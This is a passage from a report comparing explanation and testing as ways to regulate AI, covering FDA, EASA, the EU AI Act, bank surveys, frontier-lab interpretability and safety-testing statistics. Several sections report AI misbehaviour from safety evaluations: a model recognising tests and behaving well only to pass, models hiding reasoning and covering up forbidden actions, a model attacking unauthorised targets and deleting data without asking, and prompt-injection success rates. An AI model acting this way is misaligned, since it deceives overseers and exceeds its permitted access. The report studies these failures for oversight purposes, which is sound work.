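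The "basis" of a recommendation therefore includes test results. If developers tested the software only on people under 60, a doctor cannot judge its advice about a 75-year-old patient from its logic alone. The FDA does not require her to be able to follow every calculation, and it mentions machine learning among the methods that developers might summarise, so a neural network could qualify in principle.

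One of the FDA's examples fails only the fourth criterion. The software reads a patient's medical record, including the written report on her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but they do not adequately disclose which information it takes from the record or whether they kept the validation data separate from the development data. The doctor also cannot see which variables most influenced the advice. The FDA would treat the product as a device for these three reasons, two of which concern its data rather than how it produced the advice in a particular case.

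In another example, software for patients with chronic lung disease gives the doctor enough information to question its suggestions. It uses the patient's age and average daily steps to suggest options such as a scan or a breathing test. The doctor sees both inputs, a comparison with similar patients, and a warning if several days of step counts are missing. She can readily disagree with a suggestion if she knows that the patient was walking less because of a sprained ankle.

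Software that examines the mammogram itself cannot qualify, however well it explains its output, because it analyses a medical image. Software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, cannot qualify either, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, attached this second restriction to the third criterion. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, notes that moving it to the fourth changed little in practice and that the FDA still has not clarified which decisions count as urgent.

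The exemption gives developers a reason to disclose what their software does, but it can produce odd results. If two products were equally accurate, the FDA might review only the one with the poorer explanation. A developer could also sell software with weak clinical evidence under this rule, provided that the doctor can see how weak it is, leaving the doctor to notice. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, and advises that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for those suggestions. Trials are needed to find out whether doctors catch errors in practice.

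Whether software is exempt or counts as a device does not fully determine whether it is tested. A manufacturer may voluntarily test exempt software thoroughly, and the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some software that counts as a device. For example, it does not enforce them for software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy can cover software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, but not a version that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours.

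### Aviation's two kinds of explainability

Aircraft systems must be tested even when their outputs can be explained. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out what it expects of machine learning in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Companies can use the paper to prepare for certification, though it is not yet binding. EASA regards explainability as a key property of any safety-related AI system and distinguishes two kinds by who needs the explanation.

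"Development and post-ops" explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. They have time and expertise, and they want detail about the system's inner workings. EASA expects such explanations to clarify how inputs lead to outputs and to help reveal bias and unintended behaviour. "Operational" explainability is for pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers while they work. They need timely information that is relevant, valid and simple enough to use.

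If an AI assistant recommends a diversion airport after an engine fault, the pilot may need to know only that it chose the airport for its long runway and clear weather, and that it had no recent wind report. A map of the network's internal activity would be useless to her, but it might help an engineer find out why the assistant ignored a closer airport. EASA does not expect every system to provide explanations. Existing cockpit design rules suffice for a display that highlights nearby traffic, because it hardly changes the pilot's task. A system that recommends a course of action needs to provide an explanation because the pilot must decide whether to accept the recommendation.

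An explanation can also make a pilot trust a system less. EASA gives the example of an explanation that warns of a malfunction. The pilot should then rely on the system less, so an explanation that lowers trust may be working as intended.

Much of what EASA lists under explainability would be called monitoring elsewhere. A system should indicate how confident it is in each output and detect when its inputs fall outside the conditions its developers designed it for. It should also provide data for recording, so that investigators can reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs after an accident. If the system is on board, this data needs to be stored in memory that can survive a crash. The recording helps investigators establish what happened, but it does not show why the system produced its outputs.

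EASA requires a separate programme of tests as part of its "learning assurance" process. The applicant measures the model's performance on data not used in training and checks its behaviour against each requirement. The applicant also tests whether small disturbances, such as sensor noise, change the output, and how the model performs in fog or snow, on inputs unlike its training data, and on inputs designed to mislead it. Finally, the applicant must examine the training process, for example by checking whether a different random starting point produces a very different model.

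The applicant must also put a limit on how much worse the model could perform in service than in training. EASA calls the difference between the two error rates the generalisation gap, *G*. The applicant chooses a tolerance, ε, and a small probability, δ, and shows that *G* is less than ε with a probability greater than 1 − δ. One formula that EASA cites gives this bound for *n* training examples:

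*G* < √[(*d* · ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*]

Here *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the model family is. More data lowers the bound and more complexity raises it. With *d* at one million, *n* at 100 million and δ at 5%, the formula guarantees only that the gap is below about 23 percentage points. A model with a 1% error rate in training could then have an error rate of almost 24% in service and still satisfy the bound. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large neural networks, and says applicants can instead derive bounds from a large test dataset.

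EASA puts testing before explanation. It treats learning assurance as a prerequisite and considers explainability "impractical" without confidence in the system's performance. This order seems right for a pilot, because a clear reason for a bad recommendation could make her more likely to follow it. EASA also expects explanation methods to support learning assurance, for example by exposing a bias that the tests missed.

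EASA does not assume that anyone will be able to fully explain how an AI system works, so part of its framework deals with the risk that remains when an applicant cannot meet all the objectives for assurance and explanation. In the 2024 paper, EASA also planned at first to reject systems that continue to learn in service and to accept machine learning on aircraft only in components below the two highest levels of criticality, which depend on how much harm a failure could do.

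In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a software tool aviation companies use in their own work may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. This resembles the FDA's exemption but demands more of the people involved, because someone must actually verify the result, whereas the FDA's rule depends on whether a doctor could review the basis of the advice. EASA also warned that merely placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

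In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Operational explanations are less useful for these systems, because there may be no pilot to inform during operation.

### Separate duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to meet duties on both explanation and testing, which it sets out in separate articles. The table lists the main duties, with examples of what each might mean for a credit model.

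| Article | What the provider must do | Example for a credit model |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals, then measure it |
| 13: transparency | Make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly, and supply instructions | Tell the bank what a score of 640 means and for which applicants it is unreliable |
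| 14: human oversight | Design the system so that people can monitor it, disregard its output and stop it | Let a loan officer override the score |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and maintain it throughout the system's life | Keep scores dependable when application forms contain mistakes |

The duties support one another. Under Article 13, the instructions must state the system's level of accuracy, which the provider can know only from tests. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias, and they depend on the instructions for much of this. But meeting one duty does not excuse failing another. The provider of the model that misjudges newcomers could not rebut evidence of wrongful refusals by showing that every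 score came with a clear reason.

Article 13 is less clear about how much explanation it requires. A system's operation must be "sufficiently transparent", and only "where applicable" must the instructions cover its ability to provide information that explains its output. A provider could argue that a neural network complies if the bank knows what its scores mean, how accurate they are and when to distrust them. On that reading, the article requires neither an interpretable model nor a reason for each score. A stricter regulator might reply that a loan officer cannot properly interpret a score of 640 without knowing what lowered it. The wording seems to allow both readings, and the answer may well depend on how the system is used.

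These duties will apply to credit models from December 2027. They reach aviation indirectly, because Article 108 requires the EU to take them into account when it makes certain aviation rules. In response, EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, which it aims to extend later to other parts of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), a report in the aviation press, describes the proposal as the first of two stages.

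The Act takes a different approach to general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Its strictest rules for these models apply to those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate such a model by standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave badly. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The article does not require the provider to explain the model's outputs or make its inner workings understandable.

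This difference has practical reasons. A credit model makes one kind of decision, so a regulator can say who needs to understand it and why, whereas a general-purpose model may write a poem for one user and code for the next. A duty to explain the general-purpose model's inner workings might also have been impossible to meet. But without such a duty, Article 55 depends heavily on the quality of the evaluations, because an evaluator who overlooks a dangerous ability cannot count on an explanation to reveal it.

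Providers of general-purpose models must supply documentation, including to companies that build products on their models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice contains a standard form for this documentation. They still expect financial firms to know little about how the language models they use were developed, and add that some new uses have no agreed right answers to test against. A company that turns a general-purpose model into a credit-scoring product will still have to give the bank the transparency that Article 13 requires, even though it did not build the model and may be unable to explain it.

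## Why AI companies invest in explainability

Companies explain their AI systems partly to meet legal duties. Banks, insurers and their suppliers also want explanations that help them win customers, find faults and defend themselves in disputes. Developers of frontier models, such as Anthropic, hope to understand a model well enough to detect dangerous tendencies before they cause harm, an aim that no regulator has set for them.

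### Selling, repairing and defending a model

A supplier may struggle to sell a model that nobody can explain. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" in some uses, such as mortgage assessments. This slightly overstates the problem for US lenders, who may use a neural network if they can give refused applicants the specific and actual reasons. But a lender that is unsure of those reasons takes a legal risk with every refusal.

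Customers may hesitate to use a model even where the law allows it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect financial firms to be wary of models whose workings they do not know, and they count the missed uses as a drawback of opacity. The resistance often comes from inside the bank. In its *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), which covers meetings with firms in late 2025, the Bank of England attributed delays partly to cautious risk departments and traditional validation methods. A supplier that can show a risk department why its model scores people as it does may win a sale that it would not win with accuracy figures alone.

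Engineers want explanations that help them fix models. Suppose a lender's refusal rate doubles within a week. Monitoring shows the increase but not its cause. If a feature attribution attributes most of the increase to income, the engineers will check the income field first, and may find that a new application form records monthly instead of annual pay. Even a rough attribution can save them days, because they can test it by correcting the field and running the model again to see whether the problem disappears.

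Lawyers have less opportunity to check whether an explanation is true. When a refused applicant sues, a lender that has recorded its reasons can argue that the decision had lawful grounds, and a plausible reason may work as well as a true one until someone disproves it. Explanations can also help people who challenge a decision. In the Finnish case, the readable formula let investigators see at once that gender affected the score. A company that suspects a similar problem in its own model therefore has a reason to avoid examining it closely.

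### What financial firms report

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, and the consultancy EY, which found that explainability was the top issue in talks about AI between financial firms and their supervisors. The FSI paper gives neither the sample nor the percentages. The ranking also does not show the firms' motives, since explainability would come up often whether firms wanted explanations for themselves or worried about what supervisors would demand.

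*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, covered 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks. Of the firms already using AI, 81% used some method of explaining it, and more than half used at least three. The most common was feature importance (72%), which ranks inputs by their overall influence on a model. Next came Shapley values (64%), which measure an input's contribution by considering all possible combinations of inputs. Firms seemed to measure their models' performance as well as explain them, as 88% monitored accuracy or related measures.

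Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite this same survey on firms' partial understanding of their AI. In it, 46% of firms reported partial understanding and 34% reported complete understanding.

The Bank and the FCA published a successor, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did for systems from suppliers. Suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, so understanding was weaker for many of the most important systems. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns against simple comparisons with 2024 because the respondents and the scope of the questions changed. Only 105 of the 196 firms that responded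 completed the full survey, and most of the detailed findings rest on their answers.

Generative AI made up 56% of the systems in the 2026 survey. In 2024, the closest category, foundation models, accounted for 17% of uses. This change probably makes the popular methods less useful. A credit model has a short list of named inputs to rank, whereas a language model may receive a 30-page loan file.

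Many bankers also seem willing to give up explainability for better performance. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking executives in 31 countries, which the research firm FT Longitude conducted in June and July 2026. Nearly two-thirds would consider a black-box model that outperformed an explainable one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow something similar in return for safeguards such as continuous monitoring and circuit breakers, but many banks do not have them. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, 19% of banks monitored in real time whether their models were drifting, and 42% had no defined "kill switch". The software companies SAS and Microsoft sponsored the research. SAS sells risk and compliance products to banks, so it benefits if they worry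 about such gaps.

### From an "MRI for AI" to nearer safety work

Frontier developers face a different problem from lenders, who usually know which mistakes they fear, such as bad loans and unlawful refusals. Amodei argues that training could unintentionally give a powerful model a tendency to deceive people or seek power, and that this tendency might not show in its behaviour. Testers can question the model, but a deceptive model would give reassuring answers. He compares this to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He concludes that if behaviour is unreliable evidence of deception, developers have to examine the model's internal workings.

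Amodei's long-term aim is an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses in a model's safeguards. A developer would scan the model, change its training and scan it again, as a doctor checks whether a treatment is working. In April 2025 he expected such a tool within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei saw the work as urgent because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

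Amodei admitted that even a complete map of a model's concepts would not by itself reduce any risk. To get closer to using such knowledge to reduce risk, Anthropic had one team plant a flaw in a model and asked other teams to find it. Several did, some with the help of interpretability tools.

Twenty months after the essay, Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the team had mainly sought a full understanding of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of detail.

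Lindsey mostly argues that explainability work is urgent. Developers often watch for trouble by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. AI systems have also directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers need investigators who can establish why. The team also wants to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour. Completely explaining a model's internal activity has proved difficult, but translating it into text is proving tractable, which is another reason to invest. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

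The update changes the method more than the goal. Detecting most problems never strictly required a full account of the model, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing what every cell does. But the change limits what Anthropic could eventually claim. An alarm from a monitor that catches some deception is a reason to act, but the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that there is no deception. A complete account of the model might have provided stronger evidence of that.

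### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues describe turning from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems whose solution would directly help the development of highly capable AI go well. They choose problems where interpretability researchers have an advantage and check their progress with experiments.

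One of their examples comes from Anthropic. On the company's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its model Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers partly suppressed this recognition inside the model, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues conclude that interpretability can be useful long before it is complete. Here it helped fix a safety test, which is a more modest use than the scan Amodei imagined but produced a measurable result.

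Some researchers still expect to understand models completely. In 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, found that most neurons in large language models have one main function. He thinks the prospects for understanding models' mechanisms are far better than he had feared. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, discusses the finding in *I Can See Everything*. He considers the work important but some of the excitement excessive.

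This report's account of OpenAI's position comes mainly from a critic, Maria Federica Martino Lena, whose *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) examines the company's published safety report on its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor and the monitoring less reliable. It released the model anyway, treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. But monitoring is one of the ways a developer finds out whether a model is aligned, so a developer can rely on alignment to make up for poorer monitoring only if it has other evidence that the model is aligned.

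### What explanations and tests cost

Critics suspect that companies prefer explanations because they are cheap. The lender that refuses newcomers with short credit histories can use a computer to produce a reason for each refusal almost at once. To find out whether those newcomers would have repaid, it might have to lend 200 of them €5,000 each, to use invented figures, and wait two years. If the model correctly predicts that 20% will default, the lender will lose €4,000 on each of 40 loans, so the test will cost €160,000, minus the interest from the other borrowers. The test will cost less if the model overestimates defaults, but the lender cannot know that in advance.

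A lender already has a strong motive to measure how often approved borrowers default, because bad loans cost it money. When it wrongly refuses creditworthy applicants, it loses only profits that never appear in its accounts, and the applicants suffer most of the harm. Companies are therefore probably most tempted to offer an explanation instead of a test when their models' mistakes mainly harm other people.

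*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) warns that regulation could become a "box-ticking" exercise in which legal thresholds replace scientific standards. It argues that even the best explanation methods are often wrong, misleading or incomplete, and that none is clearly superior. A company that runs three methods could compare the results to catch errors, but it could also show the regulator whichever result looks best.

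The FCA raised a related concern in October 2026, when it criticised firms that concentrate on explaining how a model works instead of demonstrating good outcomes, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). But many authorities know little about the models they oversee. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey that included 130 central banks and financial authorities, only 24% of the authorities collected data on the industry's adoption of AI, according to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026).

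The companies can answer critics that they are asking for more attention to tests. Participants at the Bank of England's roundtables called for updated supervisory expectations on testing and outcomes. This is consistent with the survey of bankers, many of whom would choose a better-performing model over an explainable one. The companies' answer does not fully address the criticism, because a bank that chooses its own tests can report default rates without ever examining outcomes for newcomers.

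Explanations may well cost frontier developers more than tests do. Anthropic has paid researchers for years to study the inside of its models, while a routine benchmark needs only a set of questions and a way to score the answers. Amodei has acknowledged a commercial motive, writing that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explanations. That motive gives the company a reason to fund the research and to present its results favourably.

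### Secrecy and disclosure

A vendor can let a bank run test cases through its model without revealing the model's parameters, whereas a detailed account of how the model works might help a competitor copy it. Secrecy should therefore be a smaller obstacle to testing than to explanation. Yet in the 2026 UK survey, 81% of firms relied on vendors' assurances and contracts for highly material third-party systems. A bank without test access or audit rights cannot check whether the vendor tested its model well. Lewis Silkin lists audit rights among the terms that firms now try to negotiate.

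Frontier developers also decide much of what outsiders learn about their models, although since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from them and evaluate the models itself. Martino Lena objects that the EU's code of practice specifies at which stages developers must disclose information but largely leaves them to judge what is relevant. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous request during a test of its abilities, OpenAI scored it as having completed the task, assuming that it could have done so. Lena considers this defensible because it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it, but she thinks OpenAI presented a value judgement as a technical method.

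Amodei argued in 2025 that governments should not yet make companies scan their models, because nobody could say what such a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model, so that they could learn from one another and the public could see which companies were behaving responsibly. Anthropic's later change of course supports his caution, because a 2025 law requiring a full account of a model's mechanisms would have committed companies to a goal that Anthropic's own team has since given less priority.

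Companies still choose what to include in this kind of disclosure. Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, publish a list of the points at which developers make value judgements, such as when to stop testing. Developers would have to explain their choice at each point, but the Office would not tell them what to choose. Most explanations would concern the company's decisions, so they should reveal little about how its model works.

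## What safety testing can establish

Martino Lena wants frontier developers to explain when they decide to stop testing. The right time to stop depends on what they want to claim afterwards. Different kinds of test support different claims, and supporting a claim that a serious failure is very rare may take millions of trials.

### Five kinds of test

The test that takes the least work uses held-out data, which the developers set aside before training. Suppose a lender's neural network approves 20,000 held-out borrowers, and 3% of them defaulted. With 95% confidence, the true default rate among similar borrowers is between about 2.8% and 3.2%. This range applies only to people like those already in the lender's files, from the same branches and years. The result is also reliable only if the developers use the held-out data sparingly. If they try 50 versions of the network on it and keep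 the best, part of that version's advantage over the others will be luck.

A test at a new site uses data from a hospital, bank or city that contributed no training data. A good result supports the claim that the model's performance carries over to at least one other place. The number of sites usually matters more than the number of cases, because even 50,000 scans from one new hospital cover only one hospital. A lender can similarly test whether performance carries over to a later period by training a model on loans made up to 2023 and testing it on loans from 2024.

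In a stress test, the tester makes the conditions difficult on purpose, for example by deleting part of each application form. In an adversarial test, a person or another AI system searches for inputs that make the model fail. Both can show that a failure is possible, but neither measures how often it will happen in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, warns of this limit in tests that OpenAI built from conversations its earlier models had handled badly.

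A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks don't prove that a system is secure, because the attackers may have given up too early. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads while it works. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with more attempts would presumably succeed more often.

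A randomised comparison assigns people by chance either to the new system or to an alternative, while both are in use. It gives the strongest evidence that the system caused a difference in outcomes, because random assignment tends to make large groups similar in other respects, including those nobody recorded.

Monitoring after release measures what the system does in real use, often on a scale that no earlier test can match, and can reveal changes over time. Its main drawback is that it detects harm only after people have suffered it. It also cannot show whether applicants who were refused loans would have repaid them.

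### How much a clean record proves

Testers of a safe system will often see no failures. This puts a limit on how high the failure rate is likely to be, but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

Suppose that a system fails with the same unknown probability *p* in every trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a clean record would be very unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

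(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure to lower that limit to one in a million. If the system fails once, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials to establish the same limit.

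The 0.3% limit is an upper bound, so a system with 1,000 clean trials may have a true failure rate far below it. But a lender that used the system on 100,000 applications could not rule out 300 failures. By the same equation, if the true rate were 0.3%, an attacker who could repeat the trial 1,000 times would have a 95% chance of causing at least one failure.

OpenAI's tests of Astra show that even a large test that finds no cases of the most serious misbehaviour does not rule it out. The company had Astra continue 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, while another AI system simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It flagged 34 cases at level 3, which includes deleting data from cloud storage without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged none at level 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part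 of a broader misaligned plan.

By the 3/*n* rule, Astra could still reach level 4 as often as once in about 18,000 tasks. This estimate assumes that the monitor would have recognised every case. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of its customers, so the results do not directly measure safety outside the company.

The rule fails if the trials are not independent. A tester who puts the same 1,000 questions to a model ten times has not run 10,000 independent trials, because a model that handles a question well once will probably do so again. The trials must also resemble the conditions of use, and running more of them will not correct a mismatch.

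### Driving 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to driverless cars. In 2013, US road traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

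Real cars will sometimes be involved in fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. If the rate were the same as for human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 people would die. This would take the same 100 cars 400 years. Safer cars would need even longer because deaths would be rarer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate the safety of driverless cars before their release.

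At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, too few to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. This is almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a clean record, but their calculation does not settle how Waymo compares with human drivers, because Waymo's main measure of severe crashes combines deaths with serious injuries, and its record is not clean.

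On that measure, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies about 3 for Waymo's cars and about 58 for human drivers. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference, because a count of 3 would be hard to reconcile with an underlying average above 9. The evidence on deaths alone must be much weaker, since human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over this distance at the 2013 national rate.

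Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in three of its five areas. The 3/*n* rule shows how much these three records differ as evidence of safety. Rates are per million miles.

| Area | Miles without a human driver | Highest rate a clean record leaves possible | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
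| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because its cars have had none in either city. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers in Los Angeles, but weaker evidence in Atlanta, where they could have driven 8.6 million miles without a serious crash even with a higher rate of them than human drivers.

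The overall figures also don't show differences between types of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 crashes with injuries at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end collisions, the numbers were 88 and 169. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, so some of these were probably other drivers hitting its cars from behind.

The reliability of the comparison depends mostly on the human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) uses a benchmark drawn from police reports and matched to the vehicle types, road types and locations in Waymo's service. Many human crashes are never reported to police. Waymo corrects for this when it compares all injuries, but not when it compares serious ones, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. The company accepts that no perfect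 comparison exists.

The results also apply only where the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways. A regulator can learn almost nothing from the record about how the cars would perform on a snowy country road. If Waymo changed its software over the years, as developers normally do, the 271 million miles also combine results from several versions of the system.

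This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's doubt that test-driving could prove the cars safe before release, because Waymo accumulated these miles on public roads after removing the human driver. Waymo calls the data a "retrospective validation" and says it uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready.

### Testing a bank's model by random assignment

*How important is explainability?* (2024), a VentureBeat article by Caroline O'Brien and Elazer Edelman, proposes a test for banks. O'Brien is chief data officer at the AI company Afiniti, and Edelman is a professor of medical engineering at MIT. They argue that AI governance relies too heavily on explanations and should borrow from clinical trials, in which researchers randomly assign patients to a treatment or control group. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a company may retrain an AI model repeatedly, so O'Brien and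 Edelman prefer the continuous experiments that technology companies run on websites such as Bing.

In one example, a bank worries that its new model for pricing personal loans treats women unfairly. The model does not use gender, but other data may stand in for it. The bank randomly assigns customers to the new model or to the one it has used for 20 years, then compares the prices that men and women receive under each. If the gap is wider under the new model, that model caused the increase.

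The same design works for loan approvals. Suppose the old model approves 61% of men and 59% of women, and the new one approves 62% and 58%. The gap has grown from 2 points to 4. To detect this change, the bank has to compare four approval rates, each of which is uncertain because it comes from a limited sample. With *n* people in each group and approval rates near 60%, the variance of each rate is 0.6 × 0.4 / *n*. The four variances add up, which gives:

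*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.02² ≈ 18,800

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% two-sided significance, which limits the risk of a false alarm when the gap has not changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the bank would detect a true 2-point change, the 0.02 in the formula, four times out of five. The bank needs about 18,800 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 75,000 in total. To detect a 1-point change, it would need four times as many.

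Large banks receive that many applications, but comparisons involving small groups would require too many to be practical. The same comparison between recent immigrants and everyone else would require about 37,600 immigrants and an equal number of other applicants. If recent immigrants made up 2% of applicants, a lender would need almost 1.9 million applications to reach that number. A larger comparison group would reduce the number of immigrants needed, but only by about half. Smaller lenders could detect only very large differences.

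A bank can find out whom each model would approve without random assignment, by running both models on the same applications and comparing the decisions. This takes fewer people and puts nobody at risk. Random assignment becomes useful when the outcome also depends on how people react. For example, loan officers may override one model more often than the other, or women may turn down offers that the new model prices too high.

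The experiment shows whether the new model widens or narrows the gap in approvals between men and women relative to the old model. O'Brien and Edelman go too far when they write that it can show whether the model is fair to women. The old model may have been unfair for 20 years, and a gap in approvals does not show how many creditworthy women the bank refused.

The experiment also differs ethically from a clinical trial, whose participants normally consent, because loan applicants may never learn that chance determined which model assessed them. O'Brien and Edelman suggest introducing a new system gradually or trying it on a less risky population first. This limits the number of people exposed to a bad model, but the bank then takes longer to collect enough data to notice that the model is bad.

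### Conditions that nobody tested

OpenAI's safety report on Astra contains two similar tests with very different results. In the first, OpenAI took very difficult problems from a hacking benchmark and planted an easier target, which the model had no permission to attack, in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warned that this result did not establish that Astra would respect every limit on its authority.

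The UK's AI Security Institute then gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the challenge and attacked targets on the simulated internet, for instance by trying to get malicious code accepted into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. A regulator who had seen only OpenAI's result might have concluded that Astra stays within its limits during hacking tasks, and running OpenAI's test another 10,000 times would not have corrected that impression.

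Even a thorough test can become outdated through distribution shift, when the conditions of use no longer match those of the test. Suppose a credit model wrongly refuses 2% of locals and 20% of newcomers. If newcomers are 2% of applicants, the overall error rate is about 2.4%. If their share rises to 15%, the rate becomes 4.7%, although the model has not changed. A lender that recorded errors separately for each group could have predicted this increase. It could not have predicted the errors caused by a recession in which locals with good records started to default, because it would have no past data on how they behave in a recession.

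### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can pass a test by using a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the test data but has little to do with the problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* by training neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They used the same kind of data as other researchers had, in which the images of infected and uninfected patients came largely from different collections.

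The area under the curve measures a model's performance as the probability that it gives a randomly chosen infected patient a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. A perfect model achieves 1 and guessing achieves 0.5. The networks achieved about 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections, but only between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospitals.

The networks had partly learned to recognise where an image came from, using features such as the patient's position and the text markers that radiographers place near the edge of an X-ray. Because these features differed between the collections, they were almost as useful as a diagnosis for scoring well on the held-out images. Testing on more held-out images would have made the score more precise, but it would still have been misleading.

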